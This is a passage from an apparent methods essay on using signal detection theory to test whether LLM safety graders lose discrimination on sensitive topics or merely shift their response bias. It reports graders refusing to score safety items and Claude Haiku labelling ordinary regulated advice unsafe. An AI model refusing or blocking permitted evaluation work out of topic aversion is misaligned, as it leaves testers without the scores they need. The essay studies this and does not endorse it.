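| HarmBench | Benign | .667 | .437 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | .754 | .130 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| StrongREJECT | Benign | .667 | .311 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| BeaverDam-7B | Harmful | .811 | .108 | 2.12 | 0.18 |
| BeaverDam-7B | Benign | .489 | .089 | 1.32 | 0.69 |

For the majority vote, d′ is less than half as high on replies to benign requests, while c barely changes. The false-alarm rate rises from .100 to .234, and the share of harmful replies missed rises from 18% to 42%. A tester who looked only at the false-alarm rate might wrongly conclude that the graders had become too ready to say yes. Their loss of discrimination is closer to grader B's problem than to grader A's.

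This result doesn't show that sensitive topics impair graders, because both kinds of request were about sensitive topics. The hit rate for benign requests is based on only 45 harmful replies, and harm may be harder to spot in a reply to a benign request. For example, the majority vote missed one such reply promoting the Tide Pod Challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules.

The graders' instructions could also account for some of the false alarms. Under the StrongREJECT prompt, the grader plays a malicious actor and scores how well the reply helps with the request, so a good answer to a harmless request could get a high score without being harmful. Under the HarmBench prompt, the grader judges whether the reply is an instance of the requested behaviour, although the prompt adds that the reply should itself be harmful. BeaverDam-7B, which receives only the question and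 the answer, had a slightly lower false-alarm rate on benign requests than on harmful ones. It's not obvious why that would happen if sensitive vocabulary were the main cause of false alarms.

The false alarms had a large effect because harm was rare. The models gave 1,435 replies to benign requests, and the annotators found 45 of them (3.1%) harmful. The majority vote flagged 352 replies, of which about 26 were harmful. Its precision was about 7%, and a benchmark that used it would have reported a harm rate of 25%.

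Most of this problem comes from the low rate of harm. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, precision would be 71% if half of the replies were harmful. Even if the vote had performed as well on benign requests as on harmful ones, its precision would have been only 21% with 3.1% of replies harmful. Low precision on harmless-looking material is therefore weak evidence that a grader discriminates badly there.

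Graders can also lean the other way. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 replies from jailbreak tests, which try to get models to produce harmful content. Its published figures imply that 270 of the replies were harmful, which is enough to work out the rest:

| Grader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | .974 | .160 | 2.94 | −0.47 |
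| Phi-3.5-mini | .648 | .126 | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .174 | .009 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .059 | .006 | 0.94 | 2.03 |

Only the specialised classifier leaned toward yes. The three general-purpose models leaned toward no, the two Qwen models very strongly. These models are small, and the Qwen estimates depend on just two or three false alarms each, but the direction is clear. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether replies respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar also missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Neither set of results compares topics, but together they give reason to doubt that a safety-trained grader will say yes too often whenever a text is about a sensitive topic.

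### Disagreement about regulated advice

Some sensitive texts are not obviously harmful. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six graders assessed 300 replies about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields, such as hiring and credit scores, and 56 about more overt harms, such as violence. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On whether an English reply was safe, alpha was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for the regulated topics.

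The raw figures are less dramatic, with 92% agreement on overt harms and 74% on the regulated topics. Alpha can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if graders usually agree. The comparison also probably favours overt harms, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the replies and mostly refused or gave standard safety disclaimers in that category. Graders may have found it easy to agree that a refusal is safe.

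Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of the replies on regulated topics unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice. This looks a lot like aversion to the topics, but it could also be a stricter definition of safety. The study had no human labels to separate the two, so it gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates.

Something in the replies still affected Haiku's verdicts fairly consistently. When the study reworded replies on the regulated topics without changing their substance, Haiku gave matching verdicts about 85% of the time, and its alpha of 0.65 was the highest of the six. A test with both safe and unsafe replies would be needed to find out whether Haiku was responding to the quality of the advice or only to how much a reply resembled advice.

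### Graders that give no verdict

The clearest behavioural sign of aversion is still in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, where the Claude grader refused to score two of the six safety items. It refused the same two items for all six candidate models, so it must have been reacting to the request or to something else that stayed the same across replies.

Eight earlier sets of results from the project also had safety scores based on four items instead of six, with no note that two were missing. For example, the final model's safety score was 9.00 out of 10, but the average over all six items could have been anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3, depending on the two missing scores.

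The refusals may not reflect an aversion in the grader itself, because they came through a safety layer in Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the model. If a separate filter blocked the requests, the refusals provide little evidence about Claude's bias on sensitive items that it does grade. For a tester who only needs scores, the source of the refusals makes no difference.

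Refusals can also affect grading tasks that have nothing to do with harm. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one grader declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given the same prompts. Software that treats a refusal as a badly formatted answer would report these refusals as formatting errors.

Unlike those in the Manacá tests, the missing verdicts in *UDHRBench* depended on what the grader was supposed to detect. Fanar's safety filter disproportionately blocked verdicts on replies that violated human rights. If it mostly blocked the blatant violations, Fanar's hit rate was measured on the subtler ones that remained, and its many misses may partly reflect a harder test.

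## Why collect graded ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts?

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among signal items as among noise items, and a yes/no test cannot check this. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold for a grader. Some wrong replies invert a basic fact and others misstate one dose in a long list, so the evidence from wrong replies may vary much more than the evidence from correct ones. Kornbrot (2005) points out in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that d′ is no longer free of bias when the variation differs. Its value then depends on where the threshold is.

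Suppose the average reply with an error produces 1.43 units more evidence than the average correct reply, where a unit is the standard deviation among correct replies. Suppose also that the standard deviation among replies with errors is 1.43 units instead of 1. If a tester converts both rates to z-scores and plots them, the ROC curve becomes a straight line:

z(H) = 1.0 + 0.7 z(FA)

The slope, s, is the standard deviation of the noise evidence divided by that of the signal evidence. Here it is 1/1.43, whereas under the equal-variance model it would be 1.

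A grader could have this same curve on both cooking and overdose but use a lower threshold on overdose. On cooking, it flags 20% of correct replies and 66% of errors, which gives a d′ of 1.25. On overdose, it flags 65% of correct replies and 90% of errors, which gives a d′ of 0.88. A tester would conclude that the grader's ability was almost 30% lower on the sensitive topic, even though it is the same on both.

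Collecting more yes/no verdicts makes this mistake more convincing. With 100 replies of each kind per topic, the gap in d′ is about 1.3 standard errors, which a careful tester would attribute to chance, but with 1,000 of each it is about 4.

Subtracting z(FA) from both sides of the line shows where the gap comes from:

d′ = 1.0 − 0.3 z(FA)

As false alarms become more common, d′ falls if s is below 1 and rises if s is above 1. When s is above 1, a bias toward answering yes could therefore hide a real loss of ability.

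Some published differences don't have this problem. In Tan and colleagues' study, the majority vote had a higher false-alarm rate and a lower hit rate on replies to benign requests than on replies to harmful ones. A shift in response bias alone would move both rates in the same direction, whatever the slope of the curve. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in *AgentAbstain* is less certain. There, d′ rose by 0.41 while the false-alarm rate fell from about 21% to 9%, and a slope of 0.7 would produce 0.16 of that rise with no change in ability.

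Psychologists have had a similar dispute about belief bias. In these experiments, people judge whether a believable or unbelievable conclusion follows logically from its premises. Validity is the property being judged, and believability corresponds to the topic. According to Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a signal detection study called all the theories of the effect into question, because the apparent differences in discrimination might be artifacts of the measure. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes the alternative reading, in which a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to call an argument valid. It also cites a study that found an additional effect on accuracy under certain conditions, such as complex arguments and unlimited time. Both effects can therefore be real, and separating them requires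 more than one point on the curve.

### Turning ratings into a curve

To fix this, the tester can ask the grader for a rating, for example from 1 (surely correct) to 5 (surely contains an error). The tester then treats each rating as a possible threshold, counting only the 5s as yes, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. The table shows how a grader with the curve above might rate 1,000 replies of each kind. In each row, the last three columns count that rating and all higher ones as yes.

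| Rating | Replies with an error | Correct replies | H | FA | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 541 | 100 | .541 | .100 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 118 | 100 | .659 | .200 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 136 | 200 | .795 | .400 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 103 | 250 | .898 | .650 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 102 | 350 | 1 | 1 | – |

From the first row to the fourth, z(FA) rises by 1.67 and z(H) by 1.17, so the slope is 1.17/1.67, or 0.7. A line fits any two points perfectly, so testing whether the relationship is linear takes at least three. Points from real data also scatter, and they aren't independent, because each rate includes the counts from the rows above it. Fitting the model to the counts by maximum likelihood handles both problems better than drawing a line through the points.

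Once the tester knows s, a corrected measure of discrimination follows:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

The part in brackets is the height of the line where z(FA) is zero, so it equals 1.0 at every cut-point in the table. Multiplying it by the factor in front gives the distance between the two averages in units of the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Here d_a is √(2/1.49) × 1.0, or 1.16. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. Using d_a in place of d′ in the earlier conversion to AUC gives Φ(1.16/√2), or .79.

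A tester would fit one curve for cooking and another for overdose. If the grader only gives higher ratings on overdose, its points move up and to the right along the same curve, and d_a does not change. If it detects errors less well there, the overdose curve is lower. A yes/no test on the same replies is a useful check, because its point should fall on the rating curve if the ratings and verdicts are based on the same evidence.

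Ratings do not always change the estimate of discrimination ability. Kornbrot reanalysed data from four people who judged whether lines were long or short and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The d′ at the boundary between the two answers matched the value from the whole curve almost perfectly, and Kornbrot saw no advantage in using the more complex procedure to measure ability. The worked example suggests how this can happen, since the grader's ordinary d′ would be 1.18 if its threshold were exactly where c is zero, very close to the d_a of 1.16. Ordinary d′ becomes misleading when a tester compares two thresholds that are far apart, as they would be after a large topic shift.

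### Can a "nonparametric" measure avoid the assumptions?

Some researchers prefer measures that make no mention of bell curves. The best known for a single pair of rates is A′, which estimates the area under the ROC curve by averaging the smallest and largest areas that the pair allows:

A′ = 1 − ¼[FA/H + (1 − H)/(1 − FA)]

On the curve in the table, A′ falls from .83 at the strictest cut-point to .75 at the most lenient, although the true area is .79 throughout. d′ has the same kind of error.

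In defence of A′, Kornbrot found that it varied less across cut-points than d′ did, a surprising result because no theory predicts it. But the comparison used percentages, which favours A′ because A′ can only range from .5 to 1 for a grader that does better than chance. In the worked example, the same shift in threshold lowers A′ by 10% and d′ by 36%.

The area under a full rating curve comes closer to being free of assumptions. A tester can calculate it by counting correctly ranked pairs, with ties counting half, whatever the distributions look like. But the area depends on how many ratings the grader uses, because joining a few points with straight lines cuts off part of it. The five ratings in the table give an area of .78. A yes/no verdict from the same grader gives .73 if its false-alarm rate is .20, and .62 if the rate is .65. Kornbrot therefore advises comparing areas only between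 conditions with the same number of possible responses. This may still not be enough if a grader uses the whole scale on cooking but only the top two ratings on overdose.

Another objection to AUC is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) consider a tester who sends the most suspicious answers to a human. They prove that, for a given error rate, AUC depends only on the average share of errors caught across all possible review budgets, so a budget of 80% of the answers counts as much as a budget of 5%. For one of their models, two scores had statistically indistinguishable AUCs, but at a 5% budget, reviewing the answers flagged by one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than using the other.

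Unequal slopes make such disagreements likely, because the curves can cross. The grader in the table catches 27% of errors when it flags 1% of correct replies, while a grader with the same AUC but a slope of 1 catches only 12%. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the order reverses, and the first grader catches 84% while the second catches 88%. So if the slopes differ between cooking and overdose, the topic the grader seems to handle better may depend on the false-alarm rate. Reporting both the AUC and the hit rate at the false-alarm rate that matters in practice would reveal this.

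### Reading the probabilities of the answer words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. The most direct graded score uses the probabilities of the two answers:

p(yes) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Many researchers convert this probability to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. The items stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

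Gulati and Wunder measured how much information a yes-or-no verdict loses. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged whether their own answers were correct. Across the models and two datasets, the verdicts alone gave AUCs of .52 to .70, while p(yes) gave .70 to .87.

Commercial services that provide probabilities usually list only the 20 most likely words, but applying this limit changed the method's AUC by less than .0001. Counting every word fragment that starts with "no" as a no, including "November", changed the AUC by about .001 at most. The bigger obstacle is that some closed models don't provide probabilities at all.

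### Asking for a number, or asking many times

Any model can state a rating in words, but models tend to use very few of the available numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the ratings still clustered near the top.

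Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language model judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 9, then checked whether the answer that people preferred got the higher score. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs. Extending the scale to 99 raised GPT-4o's ties to 20% but reduced Llama 3.1 8B's from 35% to 24%.

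The probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores contain much of the information missing from its single most likely score. Wang and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, and comparing these averages gave the right answer in 72% of the pairs that GPT-4o had tied on the 9-point scale. Across all their settings, the average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

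The coarseness of stated ratings matters most at strict thresholds. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared answer-word probabilities with stated confidence for QwQ-32B, an open model, as it labelled texts safe or unsafe. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using the probabilities and 10.0% using its stated confidence. The two scores ranked the texts similarly overall. But if a grader gives its top rating to more than 1% of the safe texts, no cut-point on its scale can meet the limit. On several datasets, the model caught no unsafe texts using its stated confidence.

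A tester can also ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and use the share of yes answers. This works with any model but may take many samples. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, between 68% and 96% of the p(yes) values were within .02 of 0 or 1. An item with a p(yes) of .98 has a two-thirds chance of getting 20 yes answers out of 20, and an item at .999 almost always gets them. Twenty samples would rarely distinguish the two items, although their log-odds are 3.9 and 6.9.

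### When the grader reasons first

Graders often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The answer word then mostly repeats the conclusion they have already reached, so wrong verdicts look as certain as right ones. Chegini and colleagues describe a harmless text that a model initially gave a 9% chance of being unsafe and, after reasoning, a 99% chance. For a version of Llama 3 8B trained to detect unsafe text, reasoning raised overall accuracy but cut the hit rate at 1% false alarms from 40.0% to 13.8%. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in ratings. When GPT-4o explained itself briefly before scoring single answers, the standard deviation of its possible scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%.

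Reasoning can also help at strict thresholds if it prevents enough false alarms. In one test, QwQ-32B judged whether answers to questions about COVID-19 were faithful to a source. At a 1% false alarm rate, its hit rate was 26.6% without reasoning and 70.6% with it. Averaging the two scores raised the hit rate to 79.2%.

If a grader reasons in real use, the tester needs to know its threshold and discrimination with reasoning. Turning the reasoning off to get better-spread scores tests a different grader. Repeated sampling may be worth the extra computation here, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning and the share of yes answers reflects how often the reasoning ends in a yes. A p(yes) read after a single piece of reasoning misses most of that variation.

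### How unequal are the spreads in practice?

Cacioli's trivia study fitted the unequal-variance model to 168,000 answers from three small models, treating correct answers as signal items and wrong answers as noise items. The slopes ran from .52 to .84, compared with about .80 in human recognition memory. Slopes below 1 would mean that the evidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. The models were answering factual questions, not grading texts for harm, so we can't infer a safety grader's slopes from these results.

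The slopes also turn out to be fragile. In a companion paper, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, analysed data from the same three models and a fourth. The first study had divided the evidence into 20 bins of equal width, while the companion used eight groups with equal numbers of answers. A later version of the companion also corrected many answers that the automatic scorer had wrongly marked as errors. These are the slopes for one dataset at temperature 1:

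| Model | Equal-width bins | Equal-sized groups | Equal-sized groups, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | .63 | .86 | .91 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .57 | .81 | .78 |
| Llama 3 8B base | .78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Most of the change appeared before the labels were corrected, so the choice of cut-points is probably the main cause. The first study already contained a warning. For the base model, the line through the points had a slope of .78, but a maximum-likelihood fit of the same model gave 1.17. One estimate implies that correct answers had the more variable evidence and the other that wrong answers did. A tester who reports d_a should therefore check whether it changes when the cut-points move. (The first study also prints the formula for d_a with s attached to z(H) instead of z(FA). The companion's version is the right one for this definition of s.)

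### Why temperature can't replace ratings

Collecting yes/no verdicts at several temperatures could also give several points on a curve, but only if temperature moves the threshold and nothing else, as a change in rewards is supposed to do for people. In Cacioli's trivia study, where the answers themselves changed with the temperature, the AUC rose by more than four times the largest change the study would have treated as negligible.

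Even for a grader, which judges fixed texts, changing the temperature would not work like moving a threshold. For a one-word verdict, raising the temperature pulls every probability toward one-half, because the log-odds are divided by the temperature. Suppose a yes means that the reply is wrong. Going from temperature 1 to 2 raises the chance of a yes from 12% to 27% for one correct reply and lowers it from 88% to 73% for one wrong reply. False alarms increase and hits decrease, so the grader would appear less able to tell wrong replies from correct ones, rather than more inclined to say yes.

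In the trivia study too, instructions to be more or less cautious changed more than the criterion. A prompt that asked for caution moved the criterion by at most 0.11, but it also lowered discrimination (d_a) by 0.11 to 0.25 and made the two instruction-trained models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions.

### A measure that needs noise items

The companion paper also shows that an established measure can fail when a test lacks the structure the measure assumes. Psychologists use meta-d′ in tasks where a person first decides whether a signal is present and then says how confident they are. Ordinary d′ describes the decision, and meta-d′ describes how well the confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The ratio of the two is supposed to show how efficiently people monitor their own performance.

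Every question in a trivia test has an answer and the model always offers one, so the test has no yes/no decision and no trials without a signal. An early version of the companion paper used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ anyway, treating correct answers as signal and wrong answers as noise. Both values then came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forced their ratio to be close to 1. The small differences between models mostly tracked the slope s, with a rank correlation of .95. Cacioli replaced the ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes, a measure that requires no yes/no decision.

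The same objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang's advice to use a scale from 0 to 20. They report that it improved this ratio for every model compared with a scale from 0 to 100. But their formulas also derive d′ and meta-d′ from the same kind of table. Meta-d′ itself also rose, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a shorter scale may still be sensible for closed models.

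Correcting the labels then undermined another of Cacioli's findings. The automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it rejected answers within longer sentences. With the original labels, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence appeared. After the correction, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −.80 on one dataset and was zero on the other. Labels that are less reliable for overdose replies than for cooking replies could create a false difference between topics in the same way.

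A test that includes replies with and without errors suits signal detection theory, provided that the tester compares the grader's ratings with whether each reply contains an error. If the tester instead compares the grader's confidence in its right and wrong verdicts, the result measures how well that confidence predicts whether a verdict is right. A grader that gets 95% of its verdicts right and always states the same confidence would score zero on that measure, despite being very good at finding errors.

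## Which test items separate the property from the topic?

Ratings give a tester a whole ROC curve, but they can't help if the test items tie the property to the topic. Suppose a grader cannot detect factual errors at all. It says yes to 80% of replies on sensitive topics and 20% of replies on neutral ones, whether or not they contain errors. If 90% of the signal items are sensitive and 90% of the noise items are neutral, its overall rates are:

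H = .9 × .8 + .1 × .2 = .74

FA = .1 × .8 + .9 × .2 = .26

These rates give a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0, which would normally indicate a fairly able grader with no bias. If instead half of the signal items and half of the noise items are sensitive, both rates are .50 and d′ is 0.

Switching to AUC doesn't solve the problem. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the AUC for a mixed set of items is a weighted average of the AUCs for each pairing of groups. In the confounded test, 81% of the signal–noise pairs match a sensitive signal item with a neutral noise item, and only 18% match two items on the same kind of topic. A grader that scored replies only by topic, rating every sensitive reply above every neutral one, would get an AUC of .90 on this test and .50 on evenly crossed items.

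Splitting the results by topic would show that this grader is responding to topic, but the estimates would be imprecise. With 100 signal and 100 noise items, the false-alarm rate on sensitive topics would be based on only ten replies. If every signal item is sensitive and every noise item is neutral, a perfect error detector and a perfect topic reporter give the same answer to every item, so no statistic can distinguish them.

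### Crossing the property with the topic

The remedy is to fill all four combinations of property (present or absent) and topic (sensitive or neutral), preferably with equal numbers of items. The running example already has this form. The rates of its three graders convert to these values:

| Grader | Cooking: d′ | Cooking: c | Overdose: d′ | Overdose: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted grader | 1.99 | 0 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
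| Impaired grader | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | −2.05 |
| Topic reporter | 0 | 2.05 | 0 | −2.05 |

Even with crossed items, the tester should calculate both measures separately for each topic. Pooling the two topics gives the shifted grader a hit rate of .91, a false-alarm rate of .33 and a d′ of 1.78, which is lower than its d′ on either topic.

Psychologists have used this design to study belief in misinformation. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 Americans judge 80 headlines as true or false. Each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican had 20 headlines. On average, c was 0.66 lower for headlines that suited a person's politics than for those that didn't, while overall d′ was only 0.52.

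Two related studies suggest that response bias usually accounts for most of the effect of political agreement. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that agreement affected response bias but had no credible effect on discrimination. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found an effect of about 0.66 on the tendency to say "true" and about 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false.

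In the headline experiments, a headline that suits Democrats doesn't suit Republicans, so differences in difficulty between headlines largely cancel when both parties take part. They don't cancel this way in a test of graders, because overdose is probably a sensitive topic for every safety-trained grader. The tester therefore has to make the items themselves comparable.

### Changing one thing at a time

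A minimal pair is two texts that differ only by a small edit. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) popularised a version of this method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, because models could pass language tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appeared when the answer was yes. Gardner and colleagues made small edits that usually changed the right answer but left such patterns in place. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items, by up to 25%.

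In an overdose reply, changing "naloxone reverses opioid overdoses" to "naloxone reverses alcohol poisoning" inserts an error but keeps the topic and almost all the wording. A grader that flags both versions may be reacting to something they share, but one that reliably flags only the edited version must be responding to the edit.

Each pair has four possible outcomes: the grader gets both versions right, says yes to both, says no to both, or gets them backwards. The share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets backwards equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA). If a grader says yes to both versions of nearly every pair, the few remaining pairs show whether it can discriminate at all.

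The opposite edit changes the topic and keeps the property. Tests of hate speech detectors use both kinds. *HateCheck* (2020) contrasts "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants", which changes the property. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists the templates behind such sentences, each with a slot for a group's name, so a tester can express the same hatred toward different groups.

Sometimes both the correctness and the topic of a sentence can be changed independently. For example, "Three 5 ml spoonfuls of vanilla syrup make 15 ml" is correct. Changing 15 to 20 adds an error, and changing "vanilla syrup" to "methadone" makes the topic sensitive. Applying neither edit, either one, or both gives a correct and an incorrect version for each topic, and the arithmetic is equally hard in all four.

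However, such sentences are artificial. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested toxicity classifiers, which score comments for rudeness, on 77,000 sentences made from templates and on a large set of real comments. The real comments revealed more bias, while the templates were best at exposing very large effects tied to particular words. A grader that passes a template test could therefore still react to sensitive topics in ordinary prose.

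### Do graders notice when only the property changes?

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) used minimal pairs to test whether graders notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more definite, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, formality or clause order.

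One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of 478 pairs, the researchers kept 246 in which the edit had changed the property as intended, plus 96 control pairs. Seven graders from other model families gave scores on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each grader that kept its verdict the same on at least 90% of the control pairs.

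On average, the graders kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the control pairs, which the study calls invariance. They changed it on only 31.9% of the pairs where they should have. This second rate, responsiveness, ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study covers four domains but pools their results.

Part of the gap between 94.5% invariance and 31.9% responsiveness comes from the graders' cut-offs. If a changed verdict counts as a yes, the average hit rate is .319 and the average false-alarm rate is .055, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.1 and a c of roughly +1.0. With the same d′ and a c of zero, invariance and responsiveness would both be about 71%. The graders' discrimination was limited, but it was better than the low responsiveness suggests.

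The cut-offs also affect comparisons between graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a responsiveness of only 40.8%, well below Claude Haiku's, but it changed its verdict on 3% of the control pairs and Claude Haiku on 8%. Their d′ values are about 1.6 and 1.5. (Those percentages represent three and eight control pairs, so the data can't show which grader is better.)

Chen and colleagues didn't compare sensitive and neutral topics, so their results provide no evidence about aversion. A tester could use the same procedure on replies about cooking and replies about overdoses to see whether responsiveness is lower on the sensitive topic.

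### Cues that edits leave behind

An edit may change more than the tester intended. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which are themselves claims. In 67% of the first 46 pairs, most readers saw a difference in what the two versions claimed. Rewording the model's instructions three times did not fix this, but a program that rejected listed phrases cut the share to 11%. The study still dropped its two kinds of lengthening edit because its annotators could not agree about them.

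Trying to remove a cue can also create a new one. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing graders, was designed to keep the better answer from being longer than the worse one, so that a preference for long answers wouldn't help. But Chen and colleagues report that the better answer is the shorter one in 59.7% of the pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer does better than the 50% expected by chance. They also trained simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public sets of answer pairs, these predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time. Their accuracy was closest to chance on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers separately from their content.

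A tester can run a similar check by trying to predict which version contains the error from its length and punctuation alone. This should be done separately for each topic. If errors tend to lengthen sentences in the cooking replies but not in the overdose replies, a grader that uses length will look better at finding errors in the cooking replies, and so would look impaired on overdose.

Using a model to select the items is also risky. Gardner and colleagues advise against it because the test may then reflect that model's weaknesses. In an early version of their procedure, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the checking model judged that it had broadened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more definite, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. Graders tended to miss the same kind of edit. A checking model biased against drug-related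 content could similarly remove the overdose items that would have revealed the same bias in a grader.

### Matching difficulty across topics

Some edits are much harder for graders to notice than others. In Chen and colleagues' study, verdicts changed for 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but for only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. If most of the cooking errors were strengthened quantifiers and most of the overdose errors were removed hedges, a grader would seem about half as responsive on overdose even if the topic had no effect. Each kind of error should therefore appear equally often on both topics.

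Human readers can help check whether one kind of item is less clear than another. Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about equally often on edits to a claim's scope (90%) and to its strength (89%), and the two kinds of edit changed sentence length by similar amounts. The graders still responded to 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, and unclear items are unlikely to explain that difference. A tester could similarly check whether people with a reference book find the cooking and overdose errors at the same rate.

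Items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model, which might know less about toxicology than about boiling water. Lack of knowledge may also explain why graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* were worse at spotting unsafe financial advice than violence. One solution is to add a topic that is technical but not sensitive, such as how antacids work. If d′ is high for antacids and low for overdose, a general weakness in pharmacology is less likely to explain the low d′.

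### Labels that share the aversion

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which replies really contain errors. Suppose 100 overdose replies contain errors and 100 don't. Human labellers find every error but also mark 20 of the correct replies as wrong, because the subject alarms them. Two graders each flag 84% of the real errors. The accurate grader flags 16% of the correct replies, regardless of how the labellers marked them. The averse grader flags the same 20 correct replies as the labellers, plus 16% of the other 80.

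| Grader | True d′ | d′ measured against the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grader | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| Averse grader | 1.44 | 2.11 |

The contaminated labels reverse the ranking. They also make the accurate grader appear to lose ability on sensitive topics, because its score would fall on the overdose items but not on the cooking items.

Building the property into the test item is safer. The tester takes a reply that a reliable source confirms is correct and inserts a known error, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the subject. Borkan and colleagues included template sentences partly for this reason, since their measures assume reliable labels.

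An edit can still fail to make the intended change. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 pairs. For edits that turned a single observation into a general rule, they confirmed it in only 26 of 45. People should therefore check constructed items too, preferably by comparing the two versions without knowing which one is edited. Both versions are about the same topic, so an annotator who dislikes the topic has no reason to favour either.

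### AUC within a topic and across topics

If a grader gives graded scores, the tester can compare items across topics as well as within them. Borkan and colleagues developed this approach because toxicity classifiers had learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity. For each group, they calculate three AUCs:

- toxic against harmless texts that both mention the group, which measures discrimination within the topic;
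- toxic texts that don't mention the group against harmless texts that do, which is low when the topic causes false alarms;
- toxic texts that mention the group against harmless texts that don't, which is low when the topic causes misses.

In an early version of the classifier offered by Perspective API, a service for scoring comments, the values for template sentences with the word "homosexual" were .98, .43 and 1.00. The .98 means that the classifier almost always scored toxic sentences containing the word above harmless ones containing it. The .43 means that it scored harmless sentences containing the word above toxic sentences without it more than half of the time. In a later version, trained with extra data to reduce the bias, the .43 rose to .91.

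The three graders in the running example would produce the following AUCs, if the equal-variance model holds and the topic moves the scores themselves:

| Grader | Within cooking | Within overdose | Wrong cooking reply against correct overdose reply | Wrong overdose reply against correct cooking reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted grader | .92 | .93 | .76 | .98 |
| Impaired grader | .92 | .50 | .23 | .98 |
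| Topic reporter | .50 | .50 | .00 | 1.00 |

The within-topic values are nearly the same on both topics for the shifted grader, so a tester who calculated only those would miss the shift. Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in a model they trained to predict reoffending from data on American defendants. Its AUC was similar within each group, at .74 among Black defendants and .70 among white defendants. But when it compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who reoffended violently, it ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the defendant who did not reoffend as safer 81% of the time.

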